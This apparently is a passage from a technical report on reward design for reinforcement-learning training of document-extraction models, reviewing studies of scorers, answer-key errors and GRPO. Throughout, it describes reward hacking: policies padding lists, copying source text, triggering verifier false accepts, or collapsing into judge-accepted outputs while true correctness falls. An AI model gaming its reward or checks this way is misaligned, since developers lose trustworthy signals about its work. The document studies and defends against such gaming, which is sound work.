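Adding groundedness raised average F1 by 1.4 points, with gains on four datasets and losses on three. The error counts suggest that the model became more cautious, as missing arguments rose by 2,422, more than with any other term. Groundedness is an average over what the output contains, so leaving out a doubtful argument can raise it. Hallucinated spans, the errors this term was meant to prevent, fell by at most 196. Every other combination, including those that don't check against the source text, also reduced them by at least 152.

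Errors in span boundaries stayed rare, so there was no sign that the model learned to copy labels or whole sentences. But the reward in every run included the accuracy term, which does little to reward copying too much. The groundedness formula alone gives any copied text the maximum score, but Adjali and colleagues never trained with it alone, so their results show only what it adds to an accuracy reward.

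The small gain is also hard to interpret. An earlier method, EventRL, averages 23.5 in the paper's main results but about 27.4 in its detailed ones. The reward terms mattered less than a change to the training prompts. This change gave each attempt in a group a different set of irrelevant event types so that the rewards would vary more. Without it, all six terms together reached 22.5, slightly below the 23.6 for accuracy and format alone.

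### A reported case of learned copying

There seems to be no published case of a JSON extractor that learned to copy page text during training. The closest case is in question answering, where *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write answers from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a checking model judged to be supported by the passages. Before training, sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied, so copying was an easy way to raise the reward.

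The table shows the results for that model on one set of questions. All figures except the word counts are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
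| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The reward rose almost to its maximum while the answers got worse. Penalizing copying reduced it, but the model then declined to answer most questions. Pham and colleagues had more success when they gave credit only to supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that added information beyond the question. That solution doesn't work for invoices, where the correct invoice number must be copied from the source.

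Rewards based on source text don't always seem to cause copying. *LongR* (2026) checked whether a reward for consulting useful passages led models to copy long stretches of a document. The models' reasoning was about as long as it was with a reward for the answer alone. This is indirect evidence, because a model can copy more without writing more.

An extractor trained against an answer key can gain less by copying source text than these question-answering models can, because exact match gives no credit to an answer with extra text. Training on unlabelled documents, or scoring with recall or a lenient similarity measure, increases the risk.

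### Length limits

A 12-character limit on the invoice number rejects both "Invoice INV-20481" and a copy of the whole page. It doesn't catch a wrong value of normal length, and it suits only fields whose values are reliably short. A limit long enough for a correctly extracted loan condition also lets through a copied paragraph.

The scorer should reject a value that is too long instead of cutting it. If it cuts "INV-20481 Date 03/04/2026" to nine characters before the comparison, only "INV-20481" is left and the output gets full marks. *CoRe* (2026), which trained a model to rewrite video search queries, had a similar problem. Its reward was computed only on the part of each query within a length cap, so it was no help in detecting that the model was exceeding the cap. Within the cap, the model learned to add clauses that covered several possible meanings of the search.

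*MaskSearch* (2025), which trained models to answer questions by searching, shows that a soft penalty can also fail. With token recall as the reward, the model padded its answers with irrelevant text. The researchers then subtracted

0.2 × log₂(answer length / (8 × correct length)),

with the logarithm limited to between 0 and 4. Answers got much shorter, but the model still gamed the reward by listing candidates. The formula makes that easy, since an answer can be eight times the correct length before it loses anything. If length is in words, the whole Harbour page would still earn 0.64 as the invoice number. A language model judge worked much better as a reward, though the evaluation that showed this apparently used the same judge.

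A different problem with limiting evidence is that too little text can be as bad as too much. In *SelfCite*, citation F1 was 68.5% with a 512-token limit, 68.1% with no limit and 66.4% with a 256-token limit. In *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave evidence the full reward for length if it was at most a tenth as long as the source. This removes the incentive to shorten it further, but they didn't test training without the threshold. A tenth of a 200-page filing is still 20 pages, so an extraction scorer would also need an absolute limit.

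### Precision and boundaries

Measuring precision as well as recall penalizes extra text. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a critique-writing model produced far too many critiques when the reward measured only recall. An F1 reward worked for longer, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques. For lists of values, one-to-one matching prevents repeated values from earning extra credit.

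For a single field, token F1 still gives 0.67 to "Invoice INV-20481". Span precision gives it zero. This strictness is better for short values but can be unfair to long ones, because people may reasonably disagree about whether a loan condition starts at "The borrower shall" or at the clause before it. If the correct span has 20 words and the output adds eight, span precision is 20/28 − 8/20, or 0.31, even if the extra words are harmless. Token F1 would be 0.83. Strict boundaries therefore make sense for names and identifiers, and a milder measure for long text.

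### Formats that raw text can't meet

A schema can require values in a different form from the printed text, such as an ISO date instead of "03/04/2026" or a number instead of "£78.00". A model that copies the printed text then fails. The scorer must not normalize the output before comparing, because a copied date would earn full credit whenever the scorer parsed it correctly.

This approach only tests conversion. A model can still pick the wrong date and convert it correctly, or copy a date that the document already prints in ISO form. The approach also doesn't suit names or long text. Asking for a paraphrase of a loan condition would prevent copying, but it would also prevent exact comparison and could change the condition's meaning.

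### Support for the particular field

The entailment check from the section on grounding can catch a value copied from the wrong place, such as the invoice date in the due-date field. But it can also pass a copied paragraph that includes text the field shouldn't contain, because the source supports everything in the copy. The scorer therefore also has to check whether all of the copied text belongs in the field.

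### Decoys of the same type

A document with only one date can't test whether a model chooses the right one. If the Harbour invoice also had an order date and a delivery date, and the order of the three dates varied randomly between documents, copying the first date would be right only a third of the time. Identifiers and amounts need decoys too, such as an order number in the same format as the invoice number.

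The best evidence for penalizing decoys comes from research on reasoning over long documents. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used training documents in which they knew which parts were relevant to the question. They started with a reward for the right answer, added 0.1 times the overlap between the model's reasoning and the relevant text, and subtracted 0.3 times the overlap between the reasoning and the rest of the document. They measured overlap as the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also occurred in the text being compared.

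| Reward for Qwen3.5-9B | Average score, up to 32,000 tokens | Average score, up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| + relevant overlap | 73.4 | 61.9 |
| + relevant overlap − irrelevant overlap | 81.3 | 74.8 |

Rewarding relevant overlap alone made the model worse, even though the reward never favoured irrelevant text. With a larger model, it also slightly increased copying on two tests and doubled the length of the reasoning on one of them. The penalty alone also did badly, with an average of 72.0 on the shorter documents. Combining the reward and the penalty worked best for all three models tested.

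These results concern reasoning, not extracted values, but the same idea could apply to a reward that gives partial credit. The answer key would list the order and delivery dates as decoys, and the scorer would deduct points when the output gives either one. The penalty would need exceptions for long-text fields, because a clause on payment terms may have to mention both the delivery date and the due date, and a policy penalized for every decoy would learn to omit the delivery date.

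## What training against an extraction scorer does to a model

GRPO weights each attempt in a group by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Attempts above the mean become more likely, so if the policy already writes a wrong value occasionally and the scorer accepts it, training can make that value more common.

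Suppose the policy tries four times to extract the data from a smudged copy of the Harbour invoice, and its outputs differ only in the invoice number and the total. A strict scorer requires both fields to match exactly, while a lenient one also accepts an invoice number with one wrong character.

| Invoice number | Total | Correct cells, strict | Relative reward, strict | Correct cells, lenient | Relative reward, lenient |
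|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INV-20481 | 65.00 | 15 | +0.58 | 15 | 0 |
| INV-20487 | 78.00 | 15 | +0.58 | 16 | +1.41 |
| null | 78.00 | 15 | +0.58 | 15 | 0 |
| null | 65.00 | 14 | −1.73 | 14 | −1.41 |

Training with the lenient scorer makes only the attempt with the wrong invoice number more likely. The strict scorer also makes that attempt more likely here, because a single reward covers the whole output and the attempt has the right total. Over many groups, though, the strict scorer gives more reward to attempts with the right number. The lenient scorer gives 20481 and 20487 the same credit, so both score higher than a null but training doesn't move the policy from one to the other.

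Dividing by the standard deviation makes even tiny false accepts matter. If three attempts leave the number blank and the fourth has the near miss, with everything else equal, the fourth gets a relative reward of +1.73. It would get the same relative reward on an invoice with 6,007 cells, where the near miss is worth less than 0.02% of the score. Some versions of GRPO leave out this division.

### Training on receipts

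Wang and colleagues trained three models on 8,656 of the ReceiptBench receipts and tested them on the other 2,000. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach each model to imitate the answer keys, then trained it using GRPO with the reward described in the section on blank fields. The table shows overall F1.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.6545 | 0.7736 | 0.7950 |
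| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.6261 | 0.7723 | 0.7788 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.3807 | 0.6496 | 0.4466 |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, imitation. For the 8B model, that stage added 11.9 percentage points and GRPO added another 2.1, mainly by removing wrong values. During GRPO, the model's precision rose from 83.2% to 87.9%, while its recall, calculated from precision and F1, stayed almost the same at about 72%. For the 4B model, precision rose from 81.3% to 86.9%, while the calculated recall fell from about 74% to 71%.

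The 8B model's false positives fell from 410 to 128 for the standardized invoice date and from 398 to 142 for the invoice number. Wang and colleagues present this as a reduction in hallucinations, but the counts may also include wrong values on receipts that do have a date or number.

F1 on invoice lines fell slightly because the trained model left out too many of them, as the section on lists explained. The reward's weighting may also have contributed. The whole list is one of 19 fields, so raising its score by ten percentage points adds only 0.005 to the reward, while correcting a wrong invoice number adds 0.053. Differences in single fields could therefore easily outweigh differences in the lines when GRPO ranks the attempts.

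The 2B model collapsed on every group of fields, and its F1 on standardized dates and totals fell from 0.851 to 0.470. The reward rose at first, then dropped sharply around steps 220 to 230 as the model moved far from its starting point. Because the reward fell too, this was a breakdown of training rather than gaming. Wang and colleagues suggest that models this size are too small for the task. But InternVL3-2B also belongs to a different model family from the other two models, so size may not be the cause.

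The experiment can't show how well the reward's design works. The test uses nearly the same rules as the reward, so a wrong value that those rules accept would raise both scores. No run changes the credit for blanks or the penalty for invented values, so a reward that simply counted correct fields might have produced the same drop in false positives. More imitation training on the same receipts might also have reduced them. One run did train the 4B model with GRPO but without the imitation stage. That model scored higher on inferred fields than the one trained with both stages (0.856 against 0.842) but lower on text copied from the receipt (0.776 against 0.823).

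### Gains from fewer failed outputs

Godoy also used imitation followed by reinforcement learning to train Extract-0. The reward is zero if the JSON is invalid or a required field is missing. The first two numeric columns below come from the paper, and the last is their ratio.

| Stage | Mean reward | Valid JSON | Mean reward per valid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.232 | 42.7% | 0.54 |
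| After imitation | 0.507 | 79.9% | 0.63 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.573 | 89.0% | 0.64 |

Nearly nine tenths of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from the higher share of valid outputs. The values inside them hardly improved by this measure, and some of the small remaining gain could come from fewer missing fields. Extract-0 scored 0.573 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.457, but the test metric is also the training reward, and the 1,000 test tasks come from the same generator as the training data. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the two models would rank under exact match.

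Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues (2026), in *Typhoon OCR 2*, trained two small models to read Thai, English and Chinese documents. Almost half of the GRPO attempts for the larger model, which has two billion parameters, were full-page transcriptions in JSON. Others turned charts into JSON or answered questions about a document. An attempt earns nothing if it can't be parsed or if it reaches the limit of 6,144 tokens without finishing. Otherwise the reward is

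task score × max(0.6, 1 − 0.1k),

where k is the number of kinds of structural fault in the output, such as repeated text, a malformed table or a box outside the page. An output with a task score of 0.8 and two kinds of fault therefore earns 0.64.

Over the whole run, 5.5% of attempts scored zero. The rate was 3.5% for full-page JSON and 0.0% for charts in JSON, but 18.8% for document questions, where an ANLS below 0.5 also scores zero. The share of attempts reaching the token limit fell from 2.2% to 0.9%.

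On a separate test of 320 pages, the imitation stage raised the average number of pages with endlessly repeated text from 3.0 to 10.3, and GRPO then lowered it to 2.3. As with Extract-0, most of the gain came from avoiding complete failures. About 14 failed pages became readable, which accounts for 84% of the drop in average text error. The reward for charts in JSON, the training task closest to filling in a schema, fell from 0.867 to 0.796 during training, though the charts at the start and end were different. Training included no task for extracting named fields, and the larger model scores only 21.0 out of 100 on that task in a Thai benchmark.

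*Agents-K1* (Cao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that the extracted values themselves can improve. It describes a four-billion-parameter model trained to extract names, relations and structured records from text. Up to 0.3 of the reward depends on form, with 0.1 each for marking the reasoning, marking the answer and returning a JSON object. The rest is 0.7 times F1.

The tests give no credit for form. Average F1 over ten benchmarks rose from 0.532 to 0.565, close to the 0.575 of an untrained model eight times the size. On the five benchmarks whose data was not used in training, the average rose from 0.573 to 0.604. The benchmarks cover only names and relations, so they don't show whether the model also got better at long structured records.

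### Gates, multipliers and added terms

These three rewards treat form differently. Extract-0 uses a gate, Typhoon OCR 2 combines a gate with a multiplier, and Agents-K1 adds credit for form to credit for content. The table shows the score each would assign to some typical outputs, assuming the task score is the share of the content that is right.

| Output | Extract-0 | Typhoon OCR 2 | Agents-K1 |
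|---|---|---|---|
| Can't be parsed | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Valid, nothing right | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Valid, half right, two kinds of structural fault | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Valid, half right, no faults | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Everything right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding credit for correct form helps early in training. If no attempt gets anything right, a gate gives every attempt zero and the policy learns nothing, while Agents-K1's reward is still higher for the attempts that parse. Once every attempt has the right form, they all get the same 0.3, which doesn't affect their ranking.

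The added credit can also make a policy more cautious. Suppose a shortened list always parses and has an F1 of 0.80, while the full list has an F1 of 0.90 but is cut off one time in ten. With a gate, the full list has the higher expected reward, 0.81 against 0.80. Under Agents-K1's formula, the shortened list has the higher expected reward, 0.860 against at most 0.857, because a cut-off answer loses the credit for parsing as well as its F1.

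Neither Cao and colleagues nor Nonesung and colleagues tested their format terms separately. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) made the closest controlled comparison in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with three runs for each of three rewards. The rewards were exact match, token F1, and token F1 with a floor, which gave 0.1 to a completely wrong answer if its format was right.

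| Reward | Exact match on seven tests, mean of three runs | Range over the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 with floor | 0.307 | 0.030 |
| Token F1 | 0.305 | 0.035 |
| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.052 |

All three were far above the untrained model's 0.092. Removing the floor made no clear difference, since the version with the floor was 0.9 percentage points better in two runs and 1.0 worse in the third. In the run where this was examined, the floor raised the share of validly formatted answers from 89.3% to 98.2%, but few of the additional valid answers were correct.

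The floor did make training curves misleading, and a developer who compared reward curves would have picked the wrong run. In one set of runs, the reward with the floor had the highest peak of the three, at 0.358, but the lowest best exact-match rate, at 20.5%. Plain token F1 peaked at 0.314 with 21.9% exact matches.

The exact-match reward came last in every run, even when exact match was also the test metric. If the choice of reward made no difference, a given reward would have a 1 in 27 chance of coming last three times in a row. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that most groups contained no exact match and so gave the policy no training signal, but they didn't record how often this happened. They also cite a study of larger models in which a token F1 reward did worse than an exact-match reward because the policy stopped giving answers. An extraction reward that counts correct cells already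 gives partial credit, so the poor exact-match result isn't a reason to use edit similarity within a cell.

Gates seem right for outputs that no program can use, as long as imitation training has first made valid outputs common. A multiplier suits smaller faults because an output with no correct content still scores zero. Separate credit for form is mostly useful for helping a weak model start learning.

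### Training against scorers with known faults

The extraction studies can't show how much a scorer's mistakes matter, because none of them has an exact scorer to compare against. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that has one. A model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that mattered, such as the user's role. Each request has ten features, and a program can work out exactly which ones decided the outcome. The true score is essentially the F1 of the named features, similar to the score for a list of extracted values.

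They degraded the exact scorer in seven ways and trained a four-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps, using the exact scorer to record the true score. The true score started at 0.731. Before training, they measured each scorer's selection error, which is the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

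| Scorer | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
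| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The second and third scorers don't penalize naming too many features, and both policies learned to pad their explanations. One explanation from late in training named eight features when three decided the outcome. The scorer that checked only for sufficient features gave an average of 0.940 on new cases, while the true score was 0.667. Padding a list of invoice lines exploits recall in the same way.

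The scorer that checked only the decision soon accepted every attempt, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The first section described the same problem with schema validity.

Other faults did little harm. A scorer using outdated rules, with one rule missing, led to true scores of 0.875 and 0.840. A language model that identified the named features led to 0.865 in a single run. These two scorers sometimes gave the wrong level of reward but usually ranked explanations correctly, which matters most in GRPO.

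Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, two models and several settings. Training against the scorer that checked for sufficient features lowered the true score in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the drop was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

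A separate test on real access rules shows that F1 can hide padding. The padded model had the highest F1 of any version, 0.779, because its recall of 0.965 outweighed its low precision of 0.702. Reporting precision and recall separately exposes the padding.

### Random errors and errors a policy can reach

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of scorer errors in reinforcement learning and conclude that how often a scorer is wrong matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the error.

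Suppose a scorer accepts 10% of wrong values and rejects 20% of right ones, at random. A right value then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. In general the difference is

J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate,

and learning stops when J reaches zero. One mathematics study in the survey flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Random errors aren't always this harmless. A different model collapsed with 30% of the questions flipped, and the scorer in the table above that misread features with 15% probability left the policy worse than when it started.

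The evidence is mixed on whether random false accepts do more harm than random false rejects, although the first section argued that false accepts are usually worse. A code generation study in the survey compared the two at the same J of 0.3. The final score was 14.6 with mostly false accepts, 16.0 with mostly false rejects, and 20.8 with correct rewards. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite a mathematics study that found false rejects more damaging.

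False accepts are more dangerous when the policy can trigger them through what it writes. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which particular words could trigger a false accept. When the trigger was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct scorer. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger brought.

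The survey also includes errors that nobody planted. With one model judge, 94% of a policy's outputs became "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. With another judge, five of ten mathematics runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But some false accepts were harmless. In one study, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points.

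Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reward rises while correctness falls. Let p be the share of outputs that the scorer accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. If the scorer never rejects a right output, the share of correct outputs is p(1 − q). The reward rises with p, but over a small step of training, correctness falls if

p × (increase in q) > (1 − q) × (increase in p).

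For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 30% to 45%, the share of all outputs that are both accepted and correct falls from 42% to 38.5%.

In a simple simulation, the effect of training on correctness depended on what share of accepted outputs were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness improved throughout. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning. Wrong outputs that are already common have more influence on each update, which can make them more common still.

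Moya and colleagues then trained a half-billion-parameter language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The scorer checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the scorer accepted 99.4% of the outputs, but only 2.2% were correct. When the training also used correctness labels for a quarter of the accepted outputs and lowered the probability of those labelled wrong, 95.2% were correct.

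This experiment made gaming unusually easy, because the model had already learned to produce both right answers and accepted wrong ones, and the hint gave it a wrong answer to copy. The experiment shows how completely training can exploit a partial check, but not how often this happens with ordinary scorers. Moya and colleagues also prove that, in general, the prompts, outputs and rewards recorded during training aren't enough to identify which accepted outputs are wrong. A rising reward is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an extractor's values are right.

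### Evidence of gaming in extraction

None of the four extraction projects above reports a clear case of a policy raising its reward by exploiting a false accept. In the closest cases, the model left more out after training, such as invoice lines on ReceiptBench or event arguments when Adjali and colleagues rewarded groundedness. Omissions can improve a score without the scorer accepting anything wrong.

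Most of these projects would have had trouble detecting gaming. The final tests of ReceiptBench and Extract-0 share their rules with the reward. Agents-K1's tests remove the credit for form but compare values in the same way as the reward. Typhoon OCR 2 uses the official scorers of public benchmarks, which provide a more independent check, but mostly of transcription. The lack of reported gaming is therefore only weak evidence that none occurred.

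Experiments on other tasks show models gaming their scorers, but some apply to extraction better than others. The evidence on padding applies closely, because a list of named features is much like a list of extracted values. The evidence on the lenient judge studied by Mahmoud and colleagues applies less closely, because that judge scored long medical and science answers.

Other exploits can be inferred from a scorer's formula. Agents-K1's reward treats two empty answers as a perfect match. If half the training texts had nothing to extract, a policy that always returned a correctly formatted empty object would average a reward of 0.65. Typhoon OCR 2's reward for charts accepts numbers within 5% of the right one, so a policy could read 78 as 81 without losing any reward. Neither paper reports that a model learned either exploit.

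Such an exploit is more likely to appear in practice if the policy already produces it often. Models often misread a digit or return null, so training has many chances to reinforce those errors if the scorer accepts them. A model that has learned the schema probably returns a plain string in place of a list much less often, though ANLS* can give that string full marks. If this happened once in 10,000 attempts, one pass over ReceiptBench's training receipts with 16 attempts each would produce it about 14 times.

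## Testing a scorer and its answer key

Before training starts, developers can look for loopholes in the scorer by scoring outputs they have broken on purpose. If each output has only one kind of fault, a surprising score is easier to trace to a particular rule. The test set also needs correct outputs in unusual forms, because a scorer that rejects those is faulty too.

### Bad outputs for the Harbour invoice

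The table below shows tests of three simple scorers. All three write quantities as whole numbers and amounts with two decimals, but don't otherwise normalize values.

- The similarity scorer works much like ANLS*. It ignores nulls, gives each cell its edit similarity and replaces anything below 0.5 with zero. It pairs records to make the total similarity as high as possible, then divides the total by the number of cells that have a value in the output, the key or both.
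- The position scorer counts the cells that are identical to the key's cell in the same field and list position, including correct nulls. It divides by the key's 16 cells and ignores extra records.
- The aligned scorer pairs records to make as many cells as possible identical, and it gives two scores. The first is F1 on the 14 cells that have a value in the key, 2C / (M + 14), where C is the number of correct values and M is the number of values in the output, leaving out the due date and VAT number. The second is how many of those two fields the output correctly leaves blank.

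| Output | Similarity | Position | Aligned, values | Aligned, blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 of 2 |
| Correct, with the last line moved to the top | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 of 2 |
| Correct, with "Limited" for "Ltd" | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 2 of 2 |
| One digit changed (INV-20487) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 2 of 2 |
| Day and month swapped (2026-03-04) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 2 of 2 |
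| Due date and VAT number invented | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0 of 2 |
| Shackle line repeated at the end | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2 of 2 |
| Values in the wrong field or record | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1 of 2 |
| Surrounding text copied | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 2 of 2 |
| Only the first line returned | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 2 of 2 |
| Sixteen plausible wrong values | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 of 2 |
| All fields null, no lines | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 2 of 2 |

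In the row with misplaced values, the invoice date is in the due-date field, the invoice-date field is null, and the amounts of the two rope lines are swapped. The copied text is "Invoice INV-20481", "Harbour Supplies Ltd, Bristol, UK" and, for each description, the whole printed line with single spaces. The sixteen wrong values are the ones from the first section.

Every correct output should score higher than every faulty one, but none of the scorers achieves this. The similarity scorer gives 0.992 to the output with the wrong invoice number and 0.988 to the correct output with "Limited". It also scores the output with no correct values higher than one with five correct single fields and no lines, which would get 5/14, or 0.36.

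The position scorer gives full marks to the repeated line and halves the score of a correct output in a different order. The aligned scorer does best, but both of its scores are needed, because the output with two invented values gets a perfect first score. It also treats "Limited" the same as a wrong invoice number until someone adds "Limited" to a table of accepted variants.

A wrong invoice number lowers the score by at most 0.07 under any of the three, because it is one cell among many. The test should therefore record the result for each field as well as the total. Rerunning it after every change to the scorer shows whether a new leniency also gives credit to wrong answers.

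### Measuring false accepts and false rejects

Artificial faults don't show how often a scorer is wrong in practice. To measure that, people have to judge real outputs. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong values that the scorer accepts, and the false-reject rate is the share of right values that it rejects.

Sampling accepted and rejected values separately is more efficient. Suppose a scorer accepts 9,000 of 10,000 values. People check 200 accepted values and find 4 wrong, then check 200 rejected ones and find 30 right. Scaled up to all 10,000 values, that makes an estimated 180 wrong values among the accepted ones and 150 right values among the rejected ones.

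| | Accepted | Rejected | Scorer's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right values | 8,820 | 150 | 1.7% false rejects |
| Wrong values | 180 | 850 | 17.5% false accepts |

Although 98% of the accepted values are right, the scorer accepts more than one wrong value in six.

Many published checks measure only part of this. *Problem Solved?* describes a manual review of values that exact match had rejected but a looser scorer had accepted. Precision was 0.984 for 91 fuzzy matches and 1.000 for 37 substring matches. No whole number out of 91 gives 0.984, so that figure must come from a different count. The reported recall of 1.000 is less informative because the sample contained no values that the looser scorers had rejected.

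Two scorers can also have similar overall accuracy but opposite faults. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in the second test were artificially corrupted, so that model might accept more of the mistakes that a policy makes naturally. A scorer tested on the bad invoices above might likewise accept more natural mistakes.

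A test of a scorer should give separate error rates for each type of field, and for values and blanks. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026) breaks down an extraction system's errors this way, and the same layout would suit a scorer. The paper reports 253 rejected results out of 7,326.

| Field type | Accepted when the system gave a value | Accepted when it left a blank |
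|---|---|---|
| Category | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Number | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| Free text | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| Date | 91.8% | 69.8% |
| Table | 71.2% | 98.9% |
| All types, including yes-or-no fields | 96.4% | 96.8% |

Dates account for about 61 of the 92 wrong blanks, a problem that is not visible in the overall figures. Ten of the 74 fields account for 182 of the 253 rejections, so checking a few fields closely may be more useful than checking all of them lightly.

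The people who judge the sample shouldn't see the scorer's verdict. Horn and Keuper gave their three raters one general criterion instead of detailed scoring rules, so that agreement with a scorer wouldn't just reflect shared rules. The raters differed by an average of 1.2 points out of 10. Horn and Keuper refined their judge's prompt on 50 pairs that they left out of the final comparison. Wang and colleagues chose the weights for their line-matching formula on the same samples they used to measure its agreement with people, so the measured agreement may be slightly too high.

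A scorer's error rates need to be measured again during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based scorers in mathematics rejected more correct answers as policies became stronger. Model-based scorers were more accurate on fixed test sets but easier for a policy to exploit. Gupta and Joshi reported that adding realistic tokens to wrong answers raised false-accept rates to between 27.5% and 58% for judges based on Llama models, and to at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

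### Errors in the answer key

All these scorers assume that the answer key is right. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, reported that every public dataset they examined was full of wrong and inconsistent answers. They work for Cleanlab, which sells the error-finding software they used in the audit. They also released four replacement datasets. Their post supports the claim with examples but gives no error rate. Goh and Mueller (2026) describe the examples in more detail in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*.

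| Text | Value in the key | Is the key wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| An "examination date, 18/01/1960" | A date of birth | Yes |
| A course "at 40567" | A ZIP code | Probably, though "at" could introduce a place |
| A five-year lease starting in late 2012 | End date: "five years" | Yes, this is a duration |
| A five-year lease from January 2009 to December 2014 | End date: 31 December 2014 | Unclear |
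| Louisiana and Oklahoma in one text, Texas in another | Political entities in the first, a location in the second | Yes, the labels are inconsistent |

In the unclear case, the printed dates span six years, but a certificate in the same document gives 31 December 2013. The document supports two conflicting answers, and the key may have copied one of them accurately. The clear errors show that the datasets need checking, but a few hand-picked examples can't show how common such errors are.

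Cleaning an answer key can also change the test. To repair the financial dataset, Goh and Mueller removed five ambiguous fields and merged two others, reducing the thirteen categories to seven. Their new insurance dataset should be checked as carefully as the old ones. All five models they tested scored between 75.0% and 77.5% on its fields, which could mean that the models share a weakness or that the new key has errors.

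VAREX, the collection of computer-filled government forms, provides a better estimate of errors in the answer key. On 91 of its 1,777 documents, about 5%, none of the 18 models that could read images got every field right. Barzelay and colleagues checked a sample and attributed most of the best models' errors on these documents to mistakes left in the key. They estimate that about 1.5% of the key's fields are wrong, or roughly 316 of 21,084.

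If those errors were spread at random, they would affect about 16% of the documents. But at least one model matched the key completely on 95% of them. So the errors are probably concentrated in a few documents, unless some models made the same mistakes as the key. Barzelay and colleagues warn that among models scoring above 95%, a difference of one percentage point or less may be due to the key.

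Checking only failed outputs finds errors quickly but gives a biased sample. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, concentrates on cases where one system answered confidently but scored zero. According to the paper, the overall error rate remains unknown without a random audit. Checking only failures also misses every case where the system and the key share a mistake.

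### How training spreads a mistake in the key

A mistake in the answer key does the most harm when the policy already makes the same mistake. Suppose the Harbour key wrongly has 2026-03-04, with the day and month swapped. If every attempt in a GRPO group gives the correct date, all of them lose the same credit and their ranking doesn't change. If one attempt makes the same swap as the key, it gets a higher reward than the correct ones, and the update makes that misreading more likely.

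Mistakes in the answer key that follow a pattern are worse than isolated ones because a policy can learn the pattern and apply it to new documents. Suppose the key wrongly puts the month first for a share x of ambiguous British dates. A policy that always reads the day first is rewarded on 1 − x of these dates, and one that always reads the month first is rewarded on x. If x is above one half, training favours the wrong convention.

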